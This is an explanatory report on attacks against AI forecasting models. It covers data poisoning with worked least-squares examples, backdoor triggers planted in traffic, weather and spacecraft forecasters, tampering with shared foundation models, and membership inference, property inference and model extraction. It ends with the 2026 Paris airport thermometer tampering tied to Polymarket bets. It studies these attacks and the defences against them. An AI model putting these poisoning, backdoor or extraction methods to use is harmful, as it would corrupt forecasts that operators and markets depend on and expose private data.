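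The sceptics have the better case for large firms that use their own models and several data feeds to buy and sell heavily traded shares. Their argument is much weaker for amateurs who run similar public programs on a single feed, and for cryptocurrency exchanges with little surveillance. Even in those cases, ordinary spoofing or a false rumour may be easier than an attack designed for a particular model, because both can also fool people.

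## What happens when the historical record itself is falsified?

Falsified records can teach a forecasting model a false pattern, which it then applies to accurate new readings. In several published experiments, researchers altered a small share of the training data and could then make the model produce a false forecast of their choice, with little effect on its accuracy otherwise. But most of these researchers could change any record in the archive or ran the training themselves. Someone who controls one instrument among thousands would have much less influence, especially over a model trained on decades of data.

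### What an attacker can aim for

*Manipulating Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes poisoning that makes all of a model's predictions worse from poisoning that changes only chosen ones. The first kind might be enough for a rival who wants to ruin a wind-power trader's model. A company that sells reserve power would gain more from the second kind, if it made an otherwise accurate demand model predict too high on cold, still evenings. A model with a backdoor goes wrong only when its input contains a trigger, which is a pattern chosen by the attacker.

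False records act only through training, so the attacker has to solve one problem inside another:

choose D_p to maximise W(θ*), where θ* minimises L(D ∪ D_p, θ)

D is the genuine record, D_p is the set of false records, and L is the training error. Training on both sets produces the parameters θ*, and W measures the damage caused by a model with those parameters. The attacker calculates W over all kinds of new cases to degrade the model in general, or only over cold evenings to bias its forecasts for them. Solving the problem exactly would require retraining the model after every trial change to the false records, so researchers often alternate between adjusting those records and updating a surrogate model.

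### One false pair in a small record

An autoregressive model forecasts a series from its own past values. The simplest kind multiplies the latest value by a coefficient φ. Least squares, the standard way to fit it, picks the φ that makes the sum of the squared errors as small as possible. For pairs of a value xᵢ and the next value yᵢ, the answer is

φ = Σ xᵢyᵢ / Σ xᵢ²

Suppose the record contains the pairs (1, 0.5), (2, 1), (−1, −0.5) and (−2, −1), measured as departures from the average. Then φ is 5/10, or 0.5, and the model predicts that every departure will halve by the next step. If an attacker adds the pair (4, 4), φ rises to 21/26, or about 0.81. The forecast for the step after a reading of 2 then rises from 1.0 to about 1.6, even though that reading is accurate.

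One pair can do this because of its leverage, the influence it gains from having an input far from the average. The fitted φ is a weighted average of the ratios y/x, where each pair has a weight of x². The false pair has a ratio of 1 and a weight of 16, while the four genuine pairs average 0.5 with a combined weight of 10. The pair (1, 1) has the same ratio as (4, 4) but would raise φ only to 0.55, because its weight is 1.

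Leverage also helps to hide the false pair. The new model forecasts 3.2 where the false record shows 4, an error of about 0.8. Its error for the honest pair (2, 1) is about 0.6. An engineer looking for large errors would have little reason to suspect one pair more than the other. Checking the inputs would be more useful, since the false input, 4, is twice the largest honest one.

### One false reading, several roles

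Suppose someone tampers with a thermometer on Monday. The forecast for Tuesday starts from the false reading and is wrong, and the error becomes clear when Tuesday's accurate reading arrives. Engineers also use Monday's reading to check the forecast made on Sunday, so a good forecast may look like a bad one. When they next retrain the model, the false reading is used twice, as the value to predict from Sunday's reading and as the input for predicting Tuesday's. The model can then give wrong forecasts from accurate readings, even if the thermometer has been repaired.

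The double role also restricts the attacker, who can't just add a convenient pair to a real series. The four honest pairs above could come from two short runs of readings: 2, 1, 0.5 and −2, −1, −0.5. If the attacker changes the 1 to 4, the pairs (2, 1) and (1, 0.5) become (2, 4) and (4, 0.5). The first new pair raises φ and the second lowers it. In this case the two effects cancel exactly, and φ stays at 0.5.

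A small change to a reading can work better than a large one. Changing the 1 to 2 raises φ to 0.58, about as high as any false value in that position can push it. Changing it to 10 lowers φ to 0.25, because a spike followed by a normal reading is evidence that high values don't last. The last reading of the run, 0.5, has no successor, so it serves only as a target, and changing it to 4 raises φ to 0.85. Falsifying consecutive readings can raise φ further. Changing both the 1 and the 0.5 to 4 raises it to 1.06, and with φ above 1, the model forecasts that every departure from the average will grow.

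Models that forecast from more past values use each reading in more training examples. Alfeld, Vartanian and colleagues (2019) point out in *Attacking Data Transforming Learners at Training Time* that if a model forecasts a quarter's profit from the previous two quarters, each figure enters three training examples, once as the target and twice as an input. If a neural network forecasts 96 values from the previous 96, the same reading can appear in 192 overlapping examples.

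In one study's example, an owner who wants to sell a company shifts sales or costs between quarters so that the buyer's model learns to forecast rising profits. Some ways of doing this are legal. The study tested the attack mathematically on 100 artificial series of 100 values each, with an attacker who knew the data and the training method and wanted to pull the model's coefficients towards a chosen set. Allowing changes eight times as large reduced the remaining gap to those target coefficients by only 20% to 25%. The study measured the shift in the coefficients but not in the forecasts, so it is hard to say how much the buyer would overpay.

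### Early experiments

In the best-known early paper on the subject, *Data Poisoning Attacks against Autoregressive Models*, Alfeld, Zhu and Barford (2016) left the trained model alone and changed the recent values that it used, which would now be called input manipulation rather than poisoning. They fitted a model to US natural gas prices from 2014 and tried to create two false peaks in a ten-day forecast, each 0.15 above the average. The attacker could only raise the five latest values, by 0.1 in total, but produced both peaks. Under the same rules, an attacker who wanted two dips did well only on the later one. The paper is still useful for its examples of who could falsify a record: a hacker who creates fake visits to a website, a trader with a store of some commodity, or a paper mill that turns on heaters to raise its recorded electricity use.

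Jagielski and colleagues poisoned the training data of linear regression models in health care, lending and real estate. In one comparison, the mean squared error rose by a factor of about 156. In a model for setting doses of the blood thinner warfarin, the attack changed the doses of three-quarters of the patients by 93% on average, and for a tenth of those patients the change was 359%. Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger later added a black-box attack and tested it on another medical case in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (2020).

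These results don't carry over directly to forecasting, because patients' records are separate from one another and an attacker can add a false one without affecting its neighbours, as with the pair (4, 4). Jagielski and colleagues note that researchers rarely assume an attacker controls more than 20% of the training data. The worked example is at the top of that range, with one false pair in five.

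### Planting a backdoor in a forecast

In *BACKTIME*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024) describe what they believe is the first backdoor attack on models that forecast several related series. They used three road-traffic datasets, one weather dataset and one from electricity transformers. The models forecast the next 12 time steps from the previous 12.

The researchers begin the attack by using an ordinary model trained on clean data to find the moments it forecasts worst, because those turned out to be the easiest to poison. At each of these moments, they overwrite four readings with the trigger and the next seven with the false pattern they want the victim's model to forecast, such as a cone-shaped rise and fall. A small neural network generates each trigger to suit the readings before it. Without a limit, this network kept making the triggers larger, probably because forecasting models learn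 large deviations more easily, so the researchers capped the triggers' size. The victim then trains a model on the altered record in the usual way, and the model learns that the false pattern follows the trigger.

The table shows mean absolute errors, averaged over three neural forecasters. The distance from the false pattern is measured on inputs without a trigger for the clean model and on inputs with a trigger for the poisoned model.

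| Data | Error on normal inputs: clean model | Error on normal inputs: poisoned model | Distance from false pattern: clean model | Distance from false pattern: poisoned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (PEMS03) | 17.27 | 18.23 | 35.62 | 17.52 |
| Traffic (PEMS04) | 24.34 | 22.60 | 46.82 | 26.17 |
| Traffic (PEMS08) | 19.30 | 19.67 | 40.66 | 21.48 |
| Weather | 12.75 | 8.43 | 94.43 | 15.49 |
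| Transformers | 1.25 | 1.14 | 2.58 | 1.41 |

On the traffic data, triggered forecasts were about as close to the attacker's pattern as normal forecasts were to the actual values. The poisoned weather model was more accurate on normal inputs than the clean one. Poisoning is unlikely to improve a model, so the difference probably comes from variation between training runs, and the smaller gaps in the table may mean little.

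The elaborate trigger design didn't always matter. On PEMS04, a simpler method did equally well by running a model backwards to guess which readings would come before the false pattern. Random triggers came close on PEMS03, with a distance of 21.99, but did worse on PEMS08, with a distance of 34.69.

Lin and colleagues poisoned 3% of the moments in 30% of the series. Each poisoned moment overwrites 11 time steps, so if these stretches don't overlap, the attack rewrites about a third of each chosen series, or a tenth of all the values in the record. Two anomaly detectors still barely detected the changes, scoring 0.50 to 0.65, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

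Later attacks gave the attacker more control over the forecast. The method in *Beyond Immediate Activation* (2026) lets the false pattern appear later in the forecast instead of right after the trigger. *BadTime* (Xiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) extended the forecast under attack from 12 steps to 720. It spread the trigger over several series and timed each part to match the delay with which that series usually affects the target. The attack still worked when only 1% of the training examples were poisoned, and the error on normal inputs changed by less than 1% on average. However, the *BadTime* attacker trains the model for a customer and can change the training procedure as well as the data, whereas someone who falsifies an archive can change only the data.

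A false forecast can do more harm than one that is further from the truth. In *Mind the Intention*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) designed backdoors for local electricity networks based on how the operator uses the forecast. They changed one part of the forecast at a time to find which part raised the operator's costs most. Then they searched past data for the real stretch that would do the most damage in that part, and adjusted it slightly. In their comparison, this method caused larger operating losses than that of Lin and colleagues. A false forecast based on a real day should also look plausible to the operator.

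### Does the attacker still need live access?

A backdoor does nothing until its trigger appears in the live data, so the attacker usually has to tamper with both the training data and the live data. Someone who can already alter live readings could manipulate the input directly without any poisoning, but a backdoor works reliably with few live changes. In the scenario of Xiang and colleagues, the attacker needs to alter only a few sensors or meters briefly, because the model has already learned to respond to the trigger.

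The trigger may occur without tampering. Kotowski, Shendy and colleagues (2026), in *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models*, consider models that forecast the readings a spacecraft sends to Earth. An attacker who knows what a manoeuvre looks like in these readings could use that pattern as the trigger and make the model forecast the same event again and again. In the worst case, they write, the spacecraft could repeatedly enter safe mode, suspending normal work to protect itself. In a market, the attacker could produce the trigger by trading.

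### Finding a hidden trigger

Kotowski and colleagues ran a competition for the European Space Agency to see whether experts could reconstruct such triggers. They trained an N-HiTS network on 14 years of data from three channels of a real mission, then made 45 poisoned copies, each with its own trigger of 75 readings, or about half a day. The copies repeated the trigger in their forecasts but otherwise behaved almost exactly like the original.

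To plant each trigger, they altered one-thirtieth of the 14-year record, or nearly six months. That fraction understates how heavily the attack relied on altered data. They planted the trigger by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on new data, and the altered months made up half of the data for this step. Even then, they had to discard some triggers because the model didn't respond well enough to them.

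Only half of the 217 teams did better than a blank answer. The winner's reconstructions were off by 4.4% of the trigger's range on average, compared with 17.3% for a blank answer. Contestants had the original model for comparison and knew how long the triggers were and how the models would respond. Someone inspecting a single suspicious model might have none of this information.

*TimeGuard* (Nguyen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) adapted 13 defences from other kinds of AI to forecasting, and most were weak. Methods that discard suspicious training examples struggled because each example covers many series and the attacker changes only some of them. Other methods look for examples with unusual errors early in training, but poisoned examples soon had the same errors as clean ones. On the PEMS03 dataset, triggered forecasts were 14.2 away from the attacker's pattern without a defence and 22.4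 away with the best existing one. The paper's own method, which selects trustworthy data series by series, raised this distance to 39.3. This shows that the forecasts no longer followed the attacker's pattern, but not that they were correct.

Fine-tuning on clean data can also weaken a backdoor. Xiang and colleagues removed theirs almost entirely by fine-tuning with half of the training data, while Nguyen and colleagues saw only a partial effect on the earlier attack, from 14.2 to 18.2. The amount of clean data may explain part of the difference. An owner who suspects the whole archive may have no data known to be clean.

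### Pre-trained forecasting models

*From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026), a review, explains that forecasters used to fit a separate model to each dataset and refit it as new data arrived. If users never retrain a time-series foundation model, false records in their own archives can't poison it. But a backdoor in the published model would reach all its users, and those who never fine-tune the model would do nothing to weaken the backdoor.

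No published study appears to have planted a backdoor in Chronos, TimesFM or Moirai, so the danger to them is inferred from results on smaller models. The nearest evidence is from Nguyen and colleagues, who also tested their defence on a backdoored forecaster built on a language model. With the defence, triggered forecasts were at least five times as far from the attacker's pattern as they were without it.

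Poisoning the original training data of a foundation model could take an enormous number of false values. According to *Estimating Time Series Foundation Model Transferability via In-Context Learning* (2025), Chronos was trained on 84 billion data points, TimesFM on 100 billion and Moirai on 231 billion. One per cent of the TimesFM data would be a billion false values. However, an attacker may not need to falsify a fixed percentage of the data. If a fixed number of clear examples is enough, a large training set offers little protection. This seems to be untested for forecasting models.

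An attacker targeting only one field might also need less false data. *Forecasting Realized Volatility with Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) found that, among the models for which a count was possible, finance and economics made up at most 0.09% of the training data in all except Sundial, where the share was 1.02%. A few false financial series would therefore be mixed with little genuine financial data.

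Public datasets are a plausible route for attack because developers reuse them widely. *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* (2026) cites an audit that found the large majority of datasets in circulation had been used to train at least one model. The volatility study adds that developers don't fully document all their training data. If a public dataset turns out to be false, users may have no way to tell whether their model was trained on it.

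Tampering with the finished model avoids the problem of scale. *The Promise of Time-Series Foundation Models for Agricultural Forecasting* (2026) used four models downloaded from Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, and a fifth from a separate storage site. An attacker could take over an account that hosts such models, or fine-tune a well-known model on poisoned data and publish it as a version for, say, electricity demand. Users would expect that version to differ from the original, so comparing the two files would not reveal the tampering. The spacecraft competition used much the same method, with one clean model and a few months of altered data.

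The distinction between poisoning and input manipulation is less clear for some newer models. Tabular foundation models, which make predictions from rows of data, receive a set of solved examples with each new case and use them in place of training. Adding a false record to those examples can therefore mislead the model immediately, without any retraining. *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) studies such attacks.

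### How much of the record can an attacker falsify?

The least-squares example used a tiny record. With 1,000 honest pairs of the same kind, adding (4, 4) would raise φ only from 0.5 to 0.503. The attacker would need 250 of these false pairs to reach 0.81 again. The table shows how much of a training record would be false if data were falsified for a given period. The trading model is hypothetical.

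| Training record | One false day | One false month |
|---|---|---|
| ERA5 weather data, 1979 to 2022 | 0.006% | 0.2% |
| ECMWF's operational analyses, 2018 to 2024 | 0.04% | 1.2% |
| A trading model's last 60 days | 1.7% | 50% |

ECMWF trains the ensemble version of AIFS on both weather records, and the more recent one is the easier target. But even to reach the 1.2%, an attacker would have to falsify the weather everywhere for a month, and a single station has little influence on an analysis.

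Frequent retraining can both help and hinder an attacker. Jagielski and colleagues argue that it makes poisoning easier, because the model keeps learning from new data and attackers can contribute to some of the sources. But if the model trains only on the last 60 days, a falsified day drops out after 60 days and the attacker has to start again. In an archive that only grows, the falsified day stays permanently but makes up a shrinking share of the data.

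Reprocessing gives defenders another chance to remove false data. When a weather centre reconstructs past weather, it runs old observations through data assimilation again, and staff can exclude an instrument that has since proved unreliable. Operational analyses preserve the centre's estimate at the time, including any errors. Even after the archive is corrected, a model trained on the false version has to be retrained to benefit from the correction.

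### Which routes are realistic?

Shared models are probably the most practical way to attack many victims at once, because the attacker controls the training and the length of the record doesn't matter. Short records from a single interested party are the most open to falsification. Ten years of quarterly profits, for example, are just 40 figures, all supplied by the company, and a buyer may have nothing to compare them with.

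An intruder at a data vendor could also do serious harm. Unlike someone who tampers with a live sensor, who has to decide on each false reading without knowing what comes next, the intruder can see the whole historical record and choose the best places to change it. Lin and colleagues were in a similar position. However, customers may hold older copies of the files and notice the changes. Edits to public archives carry the same risk because many people have downloaded them. The attacker would be safer supplying false data at the source or publishing a new dataset of which no older copy exists.

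Crowdsourced sensor data is easier to falsify because almost anyone can contribute readings. Jagielski and colleagues give the example of medical devices whose owners submit false measurements, which affect a model used for many patients. One contributor has little influence in a large network, but someone who registers hundreds of devices could supply most of the data for one town. This might make forecasts for that town less accurate, but it would hardly change a global weather model.

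In federated training, several organisations build one model without sharing their data. Each trains a copy on its own records and sends the changes in the parameters to a coordinator, who averages them. Kotowski and colleagues point out that an inspector may then have no access to the poisoned data. Averaging gives little protection unless the coordinator also limits the size of each contribution. Otherwise, one of ten equal participants can shift the average by any amount by sending a change ten times as large. But the participants are usually few and known to one another, so this attack is easier for a dishonest partner, or an intruder in a partner's systems, than for an anonymous outsider.

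## What can an attacker learn or copy from a forecasting model?

An attacker who can query a forecasting model may be able to work out whose data trained it, or build a working copy. Neither attack changes the forecast, so users see nothing wrong. In one experiment, researchers identified every person whose brain recordings had trained a small model, but they had far more information than an outsider normally would. There is less evidence on copying forecasting models.

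Membership inference means finding out whether a particular record, such as one household's meter readings, was in the training data. Property inference means estimating something about the training data as a whole, such as how many of the homes have electric heating. Model extraction means building a surrogate model from the original model's inputs and outputs.

### How to test for membership

A model usually makes smaller errors on its training data than on new data. The basic test measures the error on a record and compares it with the errors on records that the model cannot have seen:

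guess "in the training data" if | y − F_θ(x) | < τ

Here x is the earlier part of the record, y is what followed, and τ is a threshold set from the unseen records. The attacker therefore needs both the record and access to the model.

This test often fails because some series are easy to forecast. Li, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *TSFMAudit*, point out that a model can have a very low error on a smooth seasonal series it has never seen. A better test divides the model's error by that of a similar reference model trained without that series. If both models are wrong by 2%, the series is probably easy to forecast, but if the reference model is wrong by 4% and the first model by only 2%, the first may have memorised something.

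*Uncovering Memorization in Time-Series Imputation Models* (Taleb, Laurent and Gazeau, 2026) compares the two tests on models that fill gaps in energy data from London households and from buildings around the world. Each test's score is the chance that it ranks a random training series above a random series from outside the training data, so guessing scores 0.5. The basic test scored 0.42 to 0.55, and the comparison with a reference model scored 0.65 to 0.77. When the owner had fine-tuned a public model on private data, the comparison scored 0.85 to 0.90. Filling a gap is easier than forecasting because the model also sees the data after the gap, so forecasting models may give different results.

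### Experiments on forecasting models

Johansson, Olsson and colleagues tested membership inference on two neural forecasters, N-HiTS and the older LSTM, in *Privacy Risks in Time Series Forecasting* (2025). They used brain recordings from hospital patients and electricity readings from Portugal. They trained each model on data from 20 patients or electricity customers to forecast 20 values from the previous 100.

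The attackers knew how the owner had trained the model, and trained 64 shadow models, which are imitations whose training data the attacker knows. In the stronger version of the attack, some shadow models had trained on the record in question and others had not. The attacker could then calculate

Λ = p(e | record included) / p(e | record left out)

where e is the target model's error on the record, and p is how likely that error would be in each group of shadow models. A value of Λ well above 1 suggests that the record was in the training data. In the weaker version, all the shadow models had trained on other people.

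The table shows the share of training records that the best attack identified. For single windows of 120 values, the attacker mistook 0.1% of the records from outside the training data for training records. For whole series, the attacker made no such mistakes in the test.

| Data and model | Single windows, stronger attack | Single windows, weaker attack | Whole series, stronger attack | Whole series, weaker attack |
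|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain recordings, N-HiTS | 23.3% | 2.4% | 100% | 42% |
| Brain recordings, LSTM | 3.8% | 2.1% | 41% | 19% |
| Electricity, N-HiTS | 6.7% | 0.9% | 73% | 13% |
| Electricity, LSTM | 4.8% | 1.3% | 38% | 9% |

The weaker attack is closer to what an outsider could do, because the stronger one required the data of all 40 people in the test, which the model's owner would have but an outsider would not. The table also shows the best of many attacks, chosen after the results were known, while a real attacker would have to choose one in advance.

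The absence of false accusations is weak evidence of the attack's accuracy, because each test included only 20 people from outside the training data. If the attacker sets the threshold at the highest of those 20 people's scores, a new person from outside the training data has about a one in 21 chance of exceeding it. An attacker who screened 10,000 people to find the 20 in the training data could therefore wrongly accuse about 475.

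Johansson and colleagues stopped training early to limit memorisation, and believe this worked. But the relative error of N-HiTS on brain recordings was 38% lower for people in its training data than for people in the test set. The attacks probably relied heavily on this gap.

The electricity results may not apply to homes. The paper calls the customers households, but it excludes those whose hourly readings averaged below 200. Even on the most cautious interpretation of the units, that cutoff is over 100 times what a typical home uses, so the remaining customers were probably businesses.

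*Membership Inference Attacks Against Time-Series Models* (Koren, Goldsteen and colleagues, 2024) reported that comparing a forecast's trend and seasonal pattern with the real ones helped identify training records in health data. In the newer tests, trend was usually among the weakest signals.

### Why a long series reveals more

A single window gives only weak evidence of membership, but a person's series contains many windows, so Johansson and colleagues multiplied the scores of all the windows together. For example, a series of 15,000 values contains 125 separate windows of 120 values. If each window multiplied the odds of membership by 1.05, together they would multiply the odds by 1.05¹²⁵, or about 445, which is strong evidence.

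This calculation assumes that the windows are independent, which they aren't. Someone with a regular routine is easy to forecast in every window, so a test that treats regularity as a sign of membership repeats the same error in all 125. The stronger attack avoids much of this problem because it compares models trained with and without the same person's data.

A long series also gives the model more chances to learn a person's habits. The researchers cut the data into overlapping windows, so one reading could appear in up to 120 training examples. A series of 15,000 values covers about 20 months of hourly electricity readings but only one minute of brain recordings. The stronger attack achieved strong results with even a small part of that minute. Longer forecasts made single windows easier to identify, and larger groups of people made the attacks less successful. A utility's model trained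 on thousands of customers would probably reveal less about each of them, but the experiment included no group that large.

### What membership reveals

Knowing that a record was in the training data matters only if the records have something sensitive in common. For example, if a hospital trained a model only on epilepsy patients, an attacker who learns that someone's record was used also learns their diagnosis. The same attack on an electricity company's model trained on all its customers reveals little more than who supplies that person's electricity. Weather models trained on public archives usually have no secret records to expose.

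Meter readings themselves are more sensitive. *Learning Defensive Policies against Diverse Inference Attacks for Smart Meter Privacy* (Zhang and Mustafa, 2026) explains that software can identify individual appliances from a home's total consumption. An attacker who has some of these readings might use a model to recover others. Taleb and colleagues used their gap-filling models to reconstruct 12 missing hours and looked for peaks in consumption, which can show when someone is at home. Models trained on the household identified 87% to 92% of the moments at or near a peak, and 75% to 80% of the moments they flagged were correct. For models trained on other households, the figures were 48% to 57% and 40% to 45%. These results are higher than one should expect for a typical home, because the researchers tested only households for which membership inference had already succeeded.

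Regular retraining might also reveal when a record was in the training data. *Timing is Everything* (Fu, Hong, Deng and colleagues, 2026) compares successive versions of a model to estimate when a record was added and removed. In the paper's example, the dates of someone's health-related queries reveal when they were ill. The experiments used language and image models, so it is uncertain how well the method would work on forecasting models. Some commercial platforms do let users query several versions of a model.

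### Large pre-trained models

Membership inference gets harder as the training data grow. According to *Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), it does little better than guessing on large pre-trained models, so researchers have begun to test whether a whole dataset, rather than a single record, was used in training.

Li and colleagues do this for time-series foundation models. They fine-tune a model briefly on the dataset in question and calculate

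a = d / w

where d is the fraction by which the error falls and w is how far the model's parameters move. A model that has seen the data before tends to improve quickly with little change. Because easy data have the same effect, the researchers compare the result with those of similar models that have not seen the dataset. They tested six foundation models and report better detection than ten methods adapted from language-model research. The comparison relies on the developers' lists of training data, which may be incomplete.

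This test is meant to check whether a model was trained on the data used to evaluate it. An attacker could use it to check whether a developer had trained on a company's confidential records, but would need the model's parameters and a copy of those records. The privacy risk is probably greater when a firm fine-tunes a public model on a small private dataset, as in the work of Taleb and colleagues, because the attacker can use the original model as the reference.

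### What is true of the training data as a whole?

Property inference doesn't require a record from the training data. *A Blackbox Model Is All You Need to Breach Privacy* (Aly, Al-Ali and colleagues, 2023) tested it on models that each forecast one Irish household's electricity use. A company might offer such a model to help customers spot faulty appliances.

The attacker feeds the model random numbers, then feeds each forecast back in as the next input. After many rounds, the output probably depends mostly on the habits the model learned in training. The researchers did this with models of about 3,400 of the 4,233 households, whose survey answers they knew, and trained a classifier to link the outputs to the answers. They then tested the classifier on the remaining fifth of the households.

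On the same scale as before, where guessing scores 0.5, the attack scored 0.81 for predicting whether someone lived alone, 0.77 for whether the household had children, and 0.74 for whether the main earner had retired. The same kind of classifier scored 0.86, 0.83 and 0.84 using the actual meter readings. The paper's abstract highlights a difference as small as one percentage point, but that was for owning a desktop computer, which the classifier predicted poorly even from the actual readings.

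A company that deletes a household's readings but keeps its model may therefore still hold much of the sensitive information. The experiment provides weaker evidence about models trained on many households, because each model in it was trained on only one. In other fields, property inference usually tries to infer a proportion in the training data. *Amplifying Machine Learning Attacks Through Strategic Compositions* (2025) gives the share of women in a dataset as an example. There is little evidence for this kind of attack on shared forecasting models.

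### Copying a model from its answers

To extract a model, an attacker sends it inputs x₁ to xₙ, records the forecasts, and trains a surrogate G to reproduce them:

minimise Σ ( G(xᵢ) − F_θ(xᵢ) )²

The surrogate doesn't need the same internal design as the original. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) distinguishes building a surrogate from stealing the model file, which gives the attacker the original. Some attackers don't need their own data. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes methods that generate inputs and refine them using the model's outputs.

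*Model extraction from counterfactual explanations* (2020) distinguishes attackers who want accurate predictions, usually for financial gain, from those who want a faithful copy to study the original. A faithful copy also reproduces the original's mistakes. An attacker who wants only accurate forecasts can often train a model on the public record of what happened, so extraction is more useful for finding out how a particular model will respond.

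Takemura, Yanai and Fujiwara (2020) ran one of the few extraction experiments on this type of prediction, described in *Model Extraction Attacks against Recurrent Neural Networks*. They copied a network trained on air-quality data and report that the copy's output correlated strongly with the original's, even with little training data. But correlation can overstate how well a copy matches the original. A copy whose every forecast was half the original's would still correlate perfectly with it, and successive air-quality readings are often so similar that a crude forecast might also score well.

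### Would it take 500 days?

Imgrund and colleagues estimate that attacking a secret weather model by trial and error would take 500 days, assuming 1,000 queries at one every 12 hours. They think building a surrogate model from published forecasts is more feasible, but expect this to be slow too, because the attacker cannot choose the inputs.

The earlier example of a temperature forecaster with 10,000 weights shows how much an attacker gains by choosing the inputs. An attacker who can send it any input can set one reading to 1 and the rest to 0, and the forecast then equals that reading's weight. At one query a second, recovering all the weights takes less than three hours, while an attacker who sees only two published forecasts a day needs about 14 years to collect 10,000. A neural network's weights can't be recovered this simply, but choosing the inputs still helps the attacker.

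Copying a weather model could take less than 500 days. A service that issues forecasts every six hours would halve the time, and an archive of old forecasts with their starting analyses could remove the wait. A global forecast also contains millions of values, so an attacker learns much more from it than from a single number.

Extraction can be even faster through a paid interface that lets customers submit their own data. At one query a second, 1,000 queries take 17 minutes. But many interfaces provide only finished forecasts, so their customers are in much the same position as readers of a public forecast. If the model's weights are public, the attacker has nothing to extract unless the service has changed the model, and even then the public version is a useful starting point.

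### What a copy is worth

A trading fund has more to lose from extraction than a weather service, because a signal loses value when others trade on it. Outsiders can rarely query a fund's model, but a client who buys its signals sees the model's outputs. If the signal is a weighted sum of five known market indicators plus a constant, the client can generally solve for the whole formula from six exact signals. Learning it from share prices would take far longer, since most price movement is unrelated to the signal. Real signals are usually more complicated, and the client may not know which indicators they use. The air-quality experiment is too different from trading to show how often such copying would work.

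A surrogate also lets the attacker prepare input manipulation in private. The order-book experiments showed that misleading patterns can carry over from one model to another, though they often failed to. To help with this, the surrogate has to respond to small changes in the data as the original does, which is harder than matching its ordinary forecasts. Published weather forecasts start from realistic states of the atmosphere, while the GenCast attack relied on patterns that may never occur naturally. A surrogate trained only on published forecasts could therefore reproduce the original's daily forecasts accurately but still be a poor guide to its weaknesses.

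## Has anyone manipulated forecasting data outside the laboratory?

People have falsified weather readings, news reports and market orders outside the laboratory, and courts have convicted some of them. Their methods were much cruder than those in the experiments. In the best-documented recent weather case, someone appears to have tampered with a thermometer at Paris's main airport in April 2026 to win bets that were settled by its official reading. Nobody has reported any change to an AI forecast.

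### The Paris temperature bets

The bets took place on Polymarket, a prediction market where people trade contracts that pay out if a given event happens. The price of a contract works as a forecast. A price of 30 cents implies roughly a 30% chance of the event (Helhoski and VanderKnyff, 2026, *The Business of Betting on Natural Disasters*). The Paris contracts depended on the day's highest temperature at one weather station, which the national weather service, Météo-France, runs at Charles de Gaulle Airport.

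On the evening of 6 April, the station recorded a sudden rise of about 4 °C. On 15 April, the temperature reached 18.8 °C in the late afternoon and began to fall, then jumped from 16.9 °C to 21.9 °C in 12 minutes, according to *France probes weather data glitch after surge in Polymarket bets*, a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times. Humidity dropped abruptly at about the same time. Each spike set that day's highest temperature.

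Reports differ on the details. Clubic (2026) and Ta Nea's *Polymarket* (2026) date the 12-minute rise to 6 April. Antena 3's *Anchetă în Franța*, which relays the New York Times, gives a slightly larger rise for 15 April. *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* (Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim) gives slightly lower winnings for that day.

| Report | 6 April: temperature | 6 April: winnings | 15 April: temperature | 15 April: winnings |
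|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Straits Times | up 4 °C | not given | 16.9 to 21.9 °C in 12 minutes | over $21,000 |
| Antena 3 | 17.8 to 21.1 °C | not given | 16.1 to 22.2 °C in half an hour | not given |
| Kennedy and colleagues | up to 22 °C | $14,000 | up to 22 °C | $20,000 |
| Clubic | up 4 °C in 12 minutes | $16,500 | up to 22 °C | $20,000 |
| Ta Nea | up about 4 °C in 12 minutes, to 22.5 °C | over $14,000 | 18 to 22 °C in a few minutes | about $20,000 |

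Bloomberg's account of the 12-minute rise is the most convincing because it gives the starting and final temperatures and cites the station's data. For the first bet, $14,000 is more likely than $16,500, since Clubic itself gives a total of $34,000 for the two days.

Reports also differ on what the second winner bet on. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The real-world consequences of gambling on the weather* (2026) describes a win of $21,398 on a high of 22 °C, while the Bloomberg report describes a bet that the high would not be 18 °C. Ta Nea reports that Bubblemaps, a firm that analyses cryptocurrency transactions, found a trader who had bought "no" contracts shortly before the second spike and made 180 times the stake. If that was the $21,000 win, the stake was about $120.

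Such returns were possible because the spikes came in the evening, when the real high had passed and traders thought the result was settled. Just before 6 p.m. on 6 April, market prices implied a 95% chance that 18 °C would be the day's high, according to Antena 3's *Metoda incredibilă prin care a fost manipulat un pariu pe meteo*. On 15 April, the implied chance of 22 °C rose from 0.1% to 95% in half an hour. Anyone planning to tamper with the thermometer in the evening would have known which temperature to beat and could have bought the winning contract for almost nothing.

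The daily high is also unusually easy to falsify, because one false reading is enough to change it. If a thermometer's reading drifted up to about 6 °C too high and back to normal over an hour, the day's average temperature would rise by only about 0.1 °C.

### Who noticed, and what they found

Traders and amateur meteorologists noticed the spikes within hours. Members of Infoclimat, a French weather association, flagged the first one that evening, and they flagged the second and reported it to Météo-France. Ruben Hallali, a meteorologist who used to work at Météo-France, had set his phone to alert him to extreme temperature changes. He watches the airport station because his company certifies insurance policies that pay out when the weather meets a set condition.

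After its technicians examined the readings and inspected the station, Météo-France filed a complaint with the airport police alleging tampering with an automated data processing system. It told DL News it based the complaint on "physical findings regarding one of our instruments" and an analysis of the sensor data. French law allows up to seven years in prison and a fine of €300,000 for this offence, according to Ta Nea.

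The evidence for tampering is strong. Neighbouring stations recorded no similar rise, which makes a burst of warm air over the region very unlikely. The drop in humidity on 15 April also fits a local source of heat. Warmer air can hold more water vapour, so heating air from 16.9 °C to 21.9 °C without adding or removing moisture lowers its relative humidity by about a quarter. A faulty thermometer would not normally affect a separate humidity sensor. The physical findings could confirm or rule out tampering, but Météo-France has not made them public.

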